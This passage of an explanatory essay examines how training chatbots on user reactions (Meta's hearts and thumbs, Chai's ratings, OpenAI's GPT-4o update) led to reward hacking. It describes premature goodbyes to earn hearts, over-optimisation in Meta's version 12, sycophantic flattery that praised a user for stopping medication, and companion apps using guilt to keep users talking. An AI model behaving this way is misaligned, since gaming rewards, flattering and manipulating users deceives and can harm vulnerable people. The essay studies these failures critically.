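| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Harmless requests refused | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase means that 1,280 messages in a million got a heart instead of 1,000. The 95% confidence interval for the increase runs from about 19% to 37%, so chance is unlikely to explain it. The smaller gain of 9.7% is less certain, with an interval from 0.7% to 19%. The calculation treats every message as independent, but many came from the same users, so the true intervals are probably wider. The second interval would include no change if it were only 8% wider.

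Both versions also scored higher on the reward model they were trained against, by 18% and 33%. Real hearts rose by less, but were still rising at the largest weight. In the earlier experiments on over-optimisation, the quality that the score was meant to predict eventually fell. Here the score was meant to predict hearts, and the losses appeared in things that hearts don't measure.

Helpfulness fell as the weight on hearts grew. Han and colleagues put the larger drop at 16%, but a percentage means little for a score with no natural zero. The difference between two scores is easier to interpret, because the helpfulness model learned from pairs of answers through the Bradley–Terry formula. If the published scores are on the original scale, a gap of 0.25 means that annotators would prefer the answer from the version trained without hearts about 56% of the time, and a gap of 0.07 means about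 52%.

It's also unclear whether hearts caused the drop. Adding hearts as a third reward reduced helpfulness from 70% of the total weight to 64% in one version and 54% in another, and Han and colleagues suggest that this left less of the training for helpfulness. They found that hearts and helpfulness mostly went together. A fourth version, with a weight of 0.3 on an unrelated goal instead of hearts, would have shown how much of the drop came from reducing helpfulness's share of the weight. The helpfulness score also comes from a reward model that was itself a training target. The version without hearts was trained hardest to raise that score, so some of its lead may not reflect a difference that annotators would notice.

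Safety violations rose by about 1.3 percentage points at both the smaller and the larger weight. Users rarely give a heart to a refusal, so the heart model scored even justified refusals low. The team tried to filter such examples out of its training data, but this barely helped. They relied on the safety reward to correct the problem, which it evidently did not fully do.

### Goodbye as a way to earn hearts

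The most visible change was that replies became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks. The rate of heart reactions rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The chatbot also began to end conversations before users had finished. When one user typed gibberish several times in a row, the version with the largest weight said goodbye each time. The version with a weight of 0.1 answered one user's greeting by saying it had been nice chatting.

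In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get a heart, because users often give one as they leave. Earlier answers may have satisfied the user, but the heart went to the last one. The reward model learned to associate farewells with hearts, and the language model raised its score by producing more farewells. This is reward hacking, because saying goodbye earlier doesn't improve the conversation.

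But farewells explain only a small part of the extra hearts. The share of messages containing "bye" was about 2.1 percentage points higher in the version with the largest heart weight than in the version without hearts. If the new farewells also got hearts at twice the average rate, they added about 21 hearts per million messages, or about 7% of the total gain of 280. Most of the rest probably came from the warmer tone.

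Han and colleagues saw no reward hacking in the version with a weight of 0.1 and considered it a healthy balance. But its use of "bye" rose more than 60% as much as the other version's, while it gained only about a third as many extra hearts. Both versions ended replies with a follow-up question only about half as often as the version without hearts. In the experiments with BlenderBot's conversations, choosing replies that would make people write back produced more questions, so how often a chatbot asked questions depended on which reaction it was optimized for rather than on whether the answers were needed.

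The team had checked for a better-known form of reward hacking, which exploits the length of replies. The heart model's scores correlated only weakly with reply length (0.10), and the trained versions' replies were about as long as before. That check could not have revealed a preference for farewells, because farewells are short.

Han and colleagues proposed, but did not test, counting predicted hearts only when a reply also has a high helpfulness score, instead of adding the two rewards together. A warm goodbye to someone who has just said hello would then earn no reward for predicted hearts, provided that the helpfulness model gave it a low score. Nie and colleagues, also at Meta, later noticed that users tended to give thumbs-up, like hearts, at the end of conversations, and concluded that such signals were unsuitable as a direct training target.

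### Whether more hearts bring people back

The team chose hearts partly because they correlated with retention, but it reports no retention figures for the three versions. It suspects that saying goodbye too often may please users briefly but reduce long-term engagement. Even if hearts caused people to stay, the regression would predict only a 0.02% increase in the odds of staying, because the rate of heart reactions rose by 0.028 percentage points, about 1/360 of the ten-point difference used in the regression. The benefit could be larger if the extra hearts reflected greater satisfaction among the many users who never react.

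A study of another product suggests that a correlation with retention is a poor guide to what a company should reward. Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, worked on Ash, a mental-health chatbot from Slingshot AI. They trained a model to predict 39 things a user might do after a reply, such as agreeing, expressing thanks, reporting an insight or coming back within some number of days. They could use any weighted mixture of these predictions to choose among four candidate replies. Simulated users continued 1,500 real conversations in which the chatbot gave the chosen replies, and a separate model estimated whether each user would return.

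Choosing replies by predicted return alone worked poorly because a single reply rarely decides whether someone comes back next week, so the predictions hardly differed between candidates. Weighting 17 signals by how closely they correlated with return worked better, but not as well as rewarding agreement from the user. Rewarding agreement raised estimated retention nearly as much as a hand-chosen mixture of 26 signals. It also produced sycophantic replies, and the simulated users wrote shorter messages and revealed less distress. Zhu and colleagues trust the order of these results more than their size, because models were used both to simulate the users and to estimate retention.

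They then ran a three-week live test of a version trained on the mixture of 26 signals, with about 6,700 users in each group. That version raised the share of users who returned the next day by 2.15 percentage points and the share who returned after a week by 2.60. By the company's own account, then, training on users' reactions can increase retention, at least in a mental-health chatbot. The live test did not separate the effect of appreciation, the signal closest to a heart, from that of the other signals, and Zhu and colleagues did not test whether the chatbot's advice was correct.

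### Cheerful answers and correct ones

Han and colleagues found that some of the messages with hearts were factual answers that seemed correct to the user. Despite these examples, the reward model appeared to be poor at telling factual from non-factual replies, and the team concluded that it was probably useful only for improving tone or style.

A reward that doesn't measure truth does not necessarily make a model less truthful, because it adds the same amount to a true answer and a false one if they are equally warm. Accuracy could still suffer in two ways. The heart reward might weaken the effect of other rewards that do favour correct answers, as may have happened with helpfulness. A model that learns to be warmer might also become more likely to say false things.

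Han and colleagues report no test of the trained versions' factual accuracy, so it is unknown whether either effect occurred. The helpfulness score can't replace such a test because it predicts annotators' preferences rather than accuracy.

Evidence for the second effect comes from models trained in a different way. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) rewrote the chatbot replies in 1,617 real conversations to be warmer while keeping their content. They trained five models, including GPT-4o and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model the same size as Meta's, to imitate the rewritten replies. They then asked the original and the warm models questions with known answers.

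| Subject of the questions | Increase in error rate after warmth training |
|---|---|
| General trivia | 4.9 points |
| Conspiracy theories and disinformation | 5.2 points |
| Common misconceptions | 8.4 points |
| Medicine | 8.6 points |

Error rates rose by 7.4 percentage points on average, and by 11 points when the user stated a false belief along with the question. Warmth itself seems to be responsible, because when the researchers trained two of the models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten in a cold, direct style, error rates ranged from 3 points higher to 13 points lower than the original models'. The study was published in *Nature* in 2026 under the more cautious title *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*.

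Meta's versions may have lost no accuracy, or less than the models that Ibrahim and colleagues trained. Those models learned only to imitate warm replies, with no helpfulness reward to counterbalance warmth, and they may have become much warmer than Meta's.

Standard benchmarks might not have revealed a loss. Four of the five warm models did about as well as the originals on tests of broad knowledge and mathematics, and the smallest did noticeably worse on one of them. The gap in errors between the warm models and the originals was widest, at almost 12 points, when users said they were sad. The rate of heart reactions to Meta AI rose most in emotional conversations, where people are more likely to say they are sad.

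## Fifteen versions of Meta's character chatbots

In its heart experiment, Meta trained three versions once and compared them. The effects of feedback over time are easier to see in a product that a company retrains every month or two on chats with earlier versions. Meta has published the fullest record of such retraining, covering its chat characters for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The companion app Chai had already tried a simpler form of it.

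### Star ratings and longer chats at Chai

Chai's users talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) tried to make these conversations longer. They used a small reward model to choose among four possible replies to each message, a method called best-of-n sampling. They trained reward models on three signals from users: star ratings from one to four, whether the user kept talking, and whether the user pressed a button to get a different reply.

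Reward models based on star ratings lengthened conversations the least. Compared with using no reward model, one that predicted ratings of at least two stars lengthened the average conversation by 8.7%, and one that predicted at least three stars lengthened it by 9.8%. Predicting four stars added 1.2%, which is less than the margin of error. Predicting whether the user would keep talking added 50.9% when the reward model was trained on 12 million examples.

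That comparison puts star ratings at a disadvantage, because a model that predicts whether a chat will continue learns almost exactly what the test measures. Ratings were also scarcer. The app asked for them on only 5% of replies, so a dataset of 50 million replies would contain at most about 2.5 million ratings. When Irvine and colleagues trained on 1.5 or 3 million examples of the different-reply signal, conversations grew by about 9%, much as they did with stars. Also, 84% of ratings were four stars, which left the reward model few bad replies to learn from.

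A 30-day test then measured how many new users were still active at the end.

| Reward model predicted that the user would | Conversation length | Users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Go on talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| Not ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Do both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The signal that increased conversation length the most increased retention the least. The two retention figures at the top of the table have margins of about 4.5 points each. If these are standard errors, the gap between the figures is only about two standard errors, so this difference in ranking needs confirming. Irvine and colleagues report no retention figures for star ratings, and their paper is an unfinished preprint with an X in place of some numbers.

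### How Meta updated its characters

Between January 2024 and April 2025, Meta built 15 versions of the model behind its character chatbots. It launched the chatbots to the public in July 2024, between versions 7 and 8. Nie and colleagues describe a cycle that the team repeated for each version.

The team first sampled conversations from its own testers and from users, and filtered out identifying details. Annotators compared replies and chose the more engaging one. They also marked replies that broke a character's instructions, and rewrote some of them. The team trained reward models on the annotators' choices. Next, language models wrote several replies to each prompt, and the team kept the highest-scoring reply if it passed a threshold. It trained the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 to imitate these replies. It then used a little DPO to fix urgent safety and style problems, and finished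 with reinforcement learning against the reward model. A one-week A/B test compared the new version with the one in use, usually with 10% of traffic going to each.

The main reward therefore came from annotators, not users. The team also built models that predicted whether a user would continue the conversation or give a thumbs-up, but decided to use them only as extra scores for ranking candidate replies for the chatbot to imitate.

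The annotators' labels quickly became outdated. A reward model trained on data up to September 2024 agreed with the annotators on 72.5% of comparisons from its own latest batch but only 57.2% of October's. For comparisons made during live chats, its accuracy fell from 60.8% to 50.3%, which is no better than guessing. Adding October's labels to the training data raised the October scores to 72.1% and 64.4%. Recent data also helped reinforcement learning, where prompts from conversations with the latest version produced 10.6% more engagement depth than prompts from older ones.

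### Eight live tests

Nie and colleagues measured engagement in two ways. *Breadth* is the share of days in the test week on which the average user engaged with the characters. *Depth* is the average amount of use over the week, such as the number of messages sent, among people who used the characters at all. The table also gives the *win rate*, the percentage of prompts on which the reward model scored the new version's reply above the old version's. The team calculated this separately for its internal test chats and for user traffic.

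| Version | Breadth | Depth | Win rate, internal | Win rate, users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.4% | +3.5% | 49.7% | 52.2% |
| 9 | +1.7% | +1.4% | 59.4% | 53.6% |
| 10 | +2.1% | +3.8% | 65.8% | 63.7% |
| 11 | +4.5% | +18.2% | 63.7% | 66.5% |
| 12 | +0.05% | −2.9% | 43.7% | 70.7% |
| 13 | +2.1% | +19.4% | 57.3% | 58.8% |
| 14 | +8.8% | +11.2% | 57.3% | 68.1% |
| 15 | +0.4% | +5.0% | 50.3% | 55.7% |

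The team counted seven of the eight versions as raising engagement, including version 8, whose changes in depth and breadth were both too small to distinguish from chance. The other six each had at least one gain that chance is unlikely to explain. The clearest gains were in depth for version 11 (95% confidence interval of about 16% to 21%) and in breadth for version 14 (about 6% to 11%).

Some of these gains came from pictures rather than better training on feedback. Version 9 let users request pictures, and in a separate comparison with a text-only version, the pictures raised breadth by 1.7%, as much as version 9's whole gain. In version 10, characters began to send pictures unprompted, which the team considered the main reason for that version's improvement.

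Depth can also rise without anyone using the product more, because the average leaves out people who stop using it. Suppose 50 people send ten messages a week and another 50 send two, for an average of six. If half of the light users leave, the average among the remaining users rises to 7.3, a gain of 22%, while the total number of messages falls. This probably doesn't explain versions 11 and 14, since their breadth rose as well, but it is a reason to distrust a rise in depth alone.

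### The failure of version 12

Version 12, from November 2024, had the highest win rate of any version on user traffic, at 70.7%. Yet breadth stayed flat and depth fell by 2.9%, with a confidence interval from about −5.6% to −0.2%. On internal chats, the reward model scored the old version's replies above the new version's more often than the reverse. A general improvement should have raised the win rate on both user traffic and internal chats.

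Nie and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning had pushed the model towards replies that the reward model could not judge reliably. This is over-optimisation in a live product. The measure that fell was a measure of user behaviour, whereas in the laboratory experiments by Gao and colleagues it was another model's score that eventually fell.

It's less clear what part thumbs-up ratings played. Nie and colleagues attribute the failure to overfitting on user traffic, meaning the model had adapted too closely to the kinds of conversation in the reward model's training data. They don't report that version 12 was trained to earn predicted thumbs-up, but they give its failure as one reason for keeping user-signal models out of reinforcement learning, so those models may have contributed to it. In a small study, predicted thumbs-up and predicted continuation mostly agreed with the main reward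 model, and both trended upward from version 7 to version 12. So these predictions apparently gave no clear warning of the failure either.

The team also noticed that version 12 used too many emojis, and afterwards changed its annotation guidelines and training data. It is unclear how large the increase was, because Nie and colleagues describe a spike in versions 11 and 12, but their table lists emojis in 20.2% of version 10's replies, 15.9% of version 11's and 16.7% of version 12's.

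A separate experiment showed that such habits can grow even when no reward favours them. The team removed all emojis from the text before the reward model scored it, so emojis could not affect the score directly. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 steps of reinforcement learning. Nie and colleagues explain that language models copy the style of earlier turns in a conversation. In user traffic, an earlier version of the chatbot wrote many of those turns, so one version's quirks can pass to the next through the prompts. The team began cleaning the prompts as well as the replies.

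Pang and colleagues suggested that a company could correct a chatbot's excesses by releasing the retrained version and collecting feedback again. At Meta, repeated releases did expose problems, but people had to identify and fix them. For example, the model often answered in English when users wrote in Hindi. The reward model gave English replies higher scores, so another round of training against it would probably have made the problem worse. The team collected extra comparisons to correct this and cut the failure rate on a difficult test set from 75% to 1.5%.

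### The 65% ceiling

After version 12, the team decided that win rates should stay below 65%, and ideally near 60%. This rule resembles stopping early in the over-optimisation experiments, because both limit the gain in the score so that it remains informative.

The evidence for that exact limit is thin. Nie and colleagues write that versions 13 to 15 kept to it, but their table lists a win rate of 68.1% on user traffic for version 14, which had the largest gain in breadth. Only a second reward model, which compared two replies directly, put version 14 just under the limit, at 64.0%. Version 11 had also succeeded with a win rate of 66.5%.

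The gap between the two win rates distinguishes the failure from the successes more clearly. It was 27 points for version 12 and at most 11 for every other version after launch. The team also watches for such gaps, but with only one failure in eight releases, any threshold is a rough guide.

### Four problems with thumbs

Nie and colleagues decided against using predicted thumbs-up as a target for reinforcement learning, and gave four reasons.

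*Delayed feedback* makes useful questions score poorly. Users tend not to rate a clarifying question, but they do rate the concrete answer that follows, so the reward model learned to score long replies above questions. Suppose a clarifying question gets a thumbs-up 1% of the time and the tailored answer after it 6%, while a long generic answer given immediately gets 4%. Asking first produces more thumbs-ups over the two turns. But Meta's reinforcement learning scored one reply at a time, so it would favour the generic answer at 4% over the question at 1%.

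A related problem is that users tend to rate replies at the end of a conversation, when the replies are full of thanks and good wishes. Nie and colleagues found that this trained the reward model to score flattery highly, and compared this effect with the sycophancy OpenAI found in ChatGPT.

The balance of thumbs-up and thumbs-down also varied a lot between uses, such as romantic role-play and making images. A reward model can therefore predict thumbs fairly well just from the type of use. Even the main reward model, trained on annotators' choices, had a bias of this kind. It gave longer conversations lower scores, so when the team picked the lowest-scoring prompts for extra training, they got four times too many from role-play and romance. The team then switched to picking the prompts whose replies varied most in score.

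Finally, the models gave too much weight to users' moods carried over from earlier turns, which can lead a delighted user to like almost any reply or an irritated user to dislike a good one.

GRPO, the reinforcement-learning method that Meta adopted, compares several replies to the same prompt, so biases from the user's mood and the type of use largely cancel out. But reinforcement learning can still raise the score by changing the reply to include fewer clarifying questions and more pleasantries.

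Using predicted thumbs only to rank candidate replies slows reward hacking but doesn't rule it out. If a model writes eight replies and the team keeps one, the choice can make any particular reply at most eight times as common. A flattering reply that the model writes once in 1,000 attempts can make up at most 0.8% of the replies kept. But this limit applies to each round separately, so if every round starts from the model that the last one produced, three rounds could in principle multiply the reply's frequency by 512.

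### Better characters and lower test scores

The characters also got better at following their instructions. In version 2, they broke them in 26.6% of test replies, for example by using the wrong tone or refusing a suitable topic. By version 8, this had fallen to 5.8%, according to a language model that judged the replies. Annotators had marked such violations while choosing the more engaging replies, so the training data rewarded following instructions as well as being engaging.

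Scores on *IFEval*, a test of how well models follow checkable instructions, rose from 59.2% in version 2 to 84.8% in version 7. But Llama scored 87.5% before Meta turned it into a character model, so the early versions had evidently lost much of this ability and later ones recovered most of it.

| Test | Llama baseline | Version 2 | Version 7 | Version 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 83.6% | 72.3% | 79.5% | 84.5% |
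| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 46.7% | 26.5% | 39.3% | 44.2% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 95.1% | 80.0% | 92.3% | 93.6% |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 68.0% | 35.4% | 50.5% | 58.7% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 80.5% | 63.4% | 77.4% | 76.2% |
| MBPP (basic programming) | 86.0% | 65.2% | 66.6% | 55.8% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 87.5% | 59.2% | 84.8% | 86.7% |

Version 7 scored below the baseline on every test in the table, with a particularly large drop in competition mathematics. The losses came from turning a general assistant into an entertaining character. Ratings from the public product could not have caused them, because the team finished this version before the launch.

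After the launch, most scores recovered, and general knowledge ended slightly above the baseline, but MBPP fell further, to 30 points below the baseline. This evidence doesn't show whether user feedback caused these changes, because the team also mixed Llama's own training data into its versions to protect the scores and changed many other things. The team published no scores on these tests for version 15.

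The tests would also have given little warning about version 12. Its scores in general knowledge and mathematics were almost identical to version 11's, and the only large drop was on MBPP, from 66.6% to 59.2%. The tests don't measure whether the characters tell users the truth in conversation, and Nie and colleagues did not report this. The share of replies with a positive tone rose from 47% in version 1 to 63% in version 8. The models that Ibrahim and colleagues trained to be warm made more factual errors while still doing well on standard tests, so stable scores don't rule out a similar loss of accuracy in Meta's characters.

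### Engagement as a measure of quality

If people return to a chatbot made for entertainment, that is reasonable evidence that it entertains them. Returning takes more effort than pressing a button, and annotators' judgements also became more favourable in the months before the launch. They preferred version 2 to GPT-4o in 38.5% of comparisons, and version 7 to GPT-4o in 46.2%.

But people can spend more time with a chatbot without enjoying it more. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) looked at how chatbots respond when users say goodbye. Across five popular companion apps, 37% of the responses used guilt, curiosity or pressure to keep the user there. The rate was 13.5% for Chai, one of the five, and zero for a sixth app, which was designed for wellbeing. The study did not include Meta's characters.

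In an experiment with 1,161 adults, people sent an average of 0.23 further messages when the chatbot said goodbye politely and 3.6 when it hinted that it had one more thing to tell them. Curiosity explained the extra messages after the hint, and anger helped explain them when the chatbot was needy or controlling, but enjoyment did not explain them in either case. In a sample of those who kept writing, three-quarters repeated that they wanted to leave.

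All of this would count as success on a measure like depth. In the three sets of conversations that De Freitas and colleagues examined, 12% to 23% of conversations included a goodbye. If a hook added 3.4 messages to each of these, the average across all conversations would rise by 0.4 to 0.8 messages. For 20-message conversations, that is a 2% to 4% increase, similar to the depth gains of versions 8 and 10. Meta AI had learned to say goodbye too early when it was trained on hearts. Training on message counts could instead reward delaying goodbyes. A longer test might reveal the problem, because the same tactics made people more inclined to stop using the app.

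Average engagement also does not show whether a product suits particular groups of users. In January 2026, Meta suspended teenagers' access to its characters while it built a new version with parental controls, as Infobae's *Meta suspende el uso de personajes de IA en sus 'apps'* (2026) reported.

Nie and colleagues tested each version for one week, which may be too short to see the appeal of a friendly character wear off. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) studied this with Llama 3.1 70B, the model Meta built its characters on. They adjusted the model's internal activity to make it more or less eager to befriend the user. About 2,000 British adults then each talked to one variant for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

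In the first session, participants rated the befriending variants 11 points more engaging, on a 100-point scale, than the ones that kept their distance. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. It fell by about 0.36 points per session, so it would have averaged slightly more than 10 points over the first five sessions. A one-week test would have missed most of the decline.

By contrast, attachment grew over the weeks, as participants felt increasingly sad about conversations ending. The increase was steeper with the befriending variants. Yet participants found those variants no more helpful, and four weeks of use had no discernible benefit for their mental or social wellbeing. Kirk and colleagues conclude that the short-term preferences commonly used in training overestimate how much people will like such behaviour in the long run.

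Their participants followed a schedule of chats, so the ratings don't show how often people would have chosen to return. Meta's gains may also have come from qualities whose appeal fades more slowly than friendliness, such as characters' ability to follow their instructions. A test of version 11 or version 14 over several months could have settled this, but Nie and colleagues report only the first week.

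## The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released a GPT-4o update to everyone because users who tried it early had liked it. It withdrew the update within days because the model flattered people and encouraged bad decisions. OpenAI had no warning like the drop in usage that Meta saw when version 12 of its character model failed. OpenAI later named thumbs ratings as a likely cause, and people now often cite the episode as proof that user feedback makes chatbots worse.

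### From rollout to rollback

OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the company had realised that the model wasn't behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the *system prompt*, the instructions a model receives before every conversation, to quickly reduce the worst of the behaviour. On Monday 28 April it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* (2025) reported that all users were back on the older model by late Tuesday.

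Users had meanwhile been posting screenshots on social media, several of which Gerken described in the BBC's *Update that made ChatGPT 'dangerously' sycophantic pulled*. ChatGPT told a user who had stopped taking medication "I am so proud of you" and praised another for getting angry at someone who had asked for directions. It also approved when a third user claimed to have diverted a trolley to save a toaster at the expense of several animals. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the model "glazes too much", slang for excessive praise, according to Axios' *AI sycophancy* (2025).

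OpenAI declined to comment on the medication case, and a screenshot doesn't show what the user had told the chatbot beforehand. But OpenAI itself wrote that the updated model had validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them to act on impulse and reinforced negative emotions.

### OpenAI's account of the cause

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on "short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. It published a fuller explanation on 2 May.

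For each update, OpenAI's engineers develop many small changes to the training process, test them separately, and then combine them into one model. The April changes included better use of user feedback, memory (which lets ChatGPT draw on a user's earlier conversations) and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's "early assessment" was that each may have contributed to the sycophancy once they were combined.

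The update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT. OpenAI believed that this and the update's other changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It said that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and had probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy. It also said that memory can make sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it had no evidence of a broad effect. OpenAI did not explain what the primary signal measured or how much weight each signal had.

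Changes that pass tests separately can fail when combined. As an invented example, suppose a candid answer earns 0.3 points more reward than a flattering one, and three changes each cut that lead by 0.12. The last column uses the formula behind DPO, with β = 0.1 and a starting model that is equally likely to write either answer.

| Changes in the update | Candid answer's lead | Share of flattering answers after training |
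|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 5% |
| One | 0.18 | 14% |
| Two | 0.06 | 35% |
| All three | −0.06 | 65% |

A team that tested each change separately would see flattery rise from 5% to at most 14%, and only if it had a test for flattery. In this example, the thumbs signal could be any one of the three changes, and removing any one of them would bring flattery down to 35%.

### More than the thumbs

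Many retellings attribute the problem to the thumbs signal alone. For example, *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, says that the new signal weakened the influence of the other reward models. OpenAI had written that the update's changes had this effect "in aggregate".

OpenAI could measure how much the thumbs signal contributed by training one model with every April change except that signal and another with only that signal, then comparing how sycophantic they are. It published no such experiment, so its account is an informed judgement, made within a week of the rollback by people who could see the training data.

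Other evidence also suggests several causes. On 28 April, Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, wrote that the company had launched the update with a system message that had "unintended behavior effects", and that the first fix had addressed this (quoted in VentureBeat, 2025). The system message is separate from training, so ratings could not have caused that part of the problem.

The timing also suggests that the April update's new signal was not the only cause. Altman complained that "the last couple of" GPT-4o updates had been too sycophantic, so the problem had started before that update. User ratings may still have contributed to the flattery in earlier updates, because OpenAI's first post says that the company already used signals such as thumbs to teach its models how to apply its behavioural guidelines.

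Studies of open models have also found that much sycophancy comes from other stages of training. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) found that imitation training generally added more social sycophancy, such as excessive validation, than any other stage. Yao and colleagues found that even raw models defer to claims in the prompt. OpenAI redoes its post-training, including the imitation stage, for every update, so a change in the example answers could also have made GPT-4o more sycophantic.

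The account that OpenAI's employees gave to reporters, by contrast, makes user approval look like the largest single cause. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation. They report that the teams who examined the update found that the "culprit" was training that gave too much weight to conversations users liked. This fits OpenAI's published account if the heavier weight on approval weakened the primary signal. However, it doesn't measure the effect of the thumbs signal alone.

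OpenAI still described user ratings as often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. A user might give one after getting broken code or an answer to a different question. Training on ratings can reduce obvious failures like these while also rewarding flattery in conversations where nothing has visibly failed.

### How the update passed its tests

OpenAI used four kinds of checks before releasing a model.

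| Check | What it covered | What OpenAI found |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests on fixed sets of prompts | Mathematics, coding, chat, personality, general usefulness | Generally good results |
| Safety tests | Mainly harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | No problem that stopped the release |
| Hands-on testing by staff | How the model felt to talk to | Some testers thought it seemed slightly off |
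| Small A/B tests | Thumbs ratings, side-by-side choices, patterns of use | Users liked it |

None of these tests measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's written rules for its models discouraged it. OpenAI was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but had not made that work part of its release process. Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

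Tests for false statements would not necessarily have stopped the update either. OpenAI was extending its tests for hallucinations (statements that a model makes up) and deception, but mostly used them to track progress, not to block releases. It has not published a comparison of the withdrawn version's factual accuracy with that of the previous version. The good offline results suggest that the model hadn't lost its skill at mathematics or coding, but they don't show whether it was more willing to confirm a user's false belief.

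Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that, to choose this version, the company's engineers made many candidates with slightly different training recipes and kept the handful that scored best on tests of intelligence and safety. Four employees told the reporters that in the A/B tests, users preferred the answers of one candidate, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

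The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly. According to three employees, the team set up a discussion channel about HH's sycophancy. OpenAI's post describes a less clear warning. It says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing and that some testers were more worried about the change in tone and style. In both accounts, the company had to weigh its testers' doubts against good test results and users' approval, and it released the model. OpenAI later described this decision as "the wrong call".

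User approval influenced the update at least three times. Ratings supplied part of the reward in training, OpenAI used A/B results to pick HH from the remaining candidates, and it then gave those results more weight than the testers' objections. Choosing the best-liked of several models is like best-of-n sampling applied to whole models instead of answers, so it adds further optimisation pressure towards user approval. And if users like flattery, more of it will raise a model's score in an A/B test based on their approval.

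The public objected within two days to a model that the test users had liked. The average user may still have liked it while a vocal minority complained, but OpenAI released no ratings from after the launch. Another likely reason is that people in an A/B test see only their own conversations. Someone who hears that their business idea is brilliant may believe it, much as participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues took flattering answers to be objective. On social media, people could see ChatGPT praising other people too. Some also set out to test it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that ChatGPT told one user, who had mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", that the idea had potential.

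Averages also hide serious harm to a few people. When OpenAI later examined a sample of conversations, it found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users. An A/B test with 100,000 users would include about 70 such people. Even if the new version were dangerous for all of them, the average rating would barely change, and some of them might give it a thumbs-up.

### Promised changes and a partial remedy

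OpenAI promised to treat problems with personality, reliability, hallucination and deception as possible reasons to block a release, even when A/B test results looked good. It began adding sycophancy tests to its release process and said it would give more weight to its staff's hands-on impressions. It also planned to let volunteers test some updates early and comment on them directly, and promised to publish each update's known limitations.

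The first post had instead promised to revise how the company used feedback so as to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". This might help if people tire of flattery, as Kirk and colleagues' participants partly did over four weeks. But people had also come back to HH more often than to its rivals, so a company that used daily return rates instead of thumbs ratings would still have picked HH. Measuring longer-term satisfaction might have led to a different choice, but it doesn't measure whether advice is correct.

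The rollback only partly fixed the problem. OpenAI went back to a version from late March, known internally as GG, which Hill and Valentino-DeVries count among the updates that Altman had called too sycophantic. They report that the company did not return to an older model because it wanted to keep GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. The same set of parameters held both the gains and the flattery, so OpenAI could not remove the flattery and keep the gains until it had trained a new model.

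GPT-4o remained the default until August. The New York Times found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT in 2025. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. HH can't have caused all of these cases, because most users had it for only a few days, and the reporting does not establish how many would have happened with a less agreeable chatbot. By October 2026, people had filed at least 13 lawsuits over alleged harm from GPT-4o, according to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report.

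### Measuring sycophancy

When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, it published sycophancy scores in the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), its report of the new model's safety results. OpenAI trained GPT-5 directly against sycophancy rather than relying on the system prompt, which it said has a more limited effect. It scored the model's answers for sycophancy in conversations that resembled real use, and used the scores as a reward signal.

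| Model | Sycophancy score on fixed prompts (lower is better) | Change in real use against GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, latest version | 0.145 | – |
| GPT-5, standard model | 0.052 | −69% for free users, −75% for paying users |
| GPT-5, reasoning model | 0.040 | No figure |

The standard model's score was a little over a third of GPT-4o's. The figures from real use came from a random sample of answers in early A/B tests, and OpenAI called them preliminary. The comparison is with the version of GPT-4o in use by then, so it doesn't show how sycophantic the withdrawn version was.

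These results also call for caution because OpenAI trained GPT-5 to do well on a sycophancy score and then reported a sycophancy score, without saying whether the two used different judges. A model trained this way might learn to reward hack the sycophancy score by avoiding the phrases a judge flags while still agreeing with users in subtler ways.

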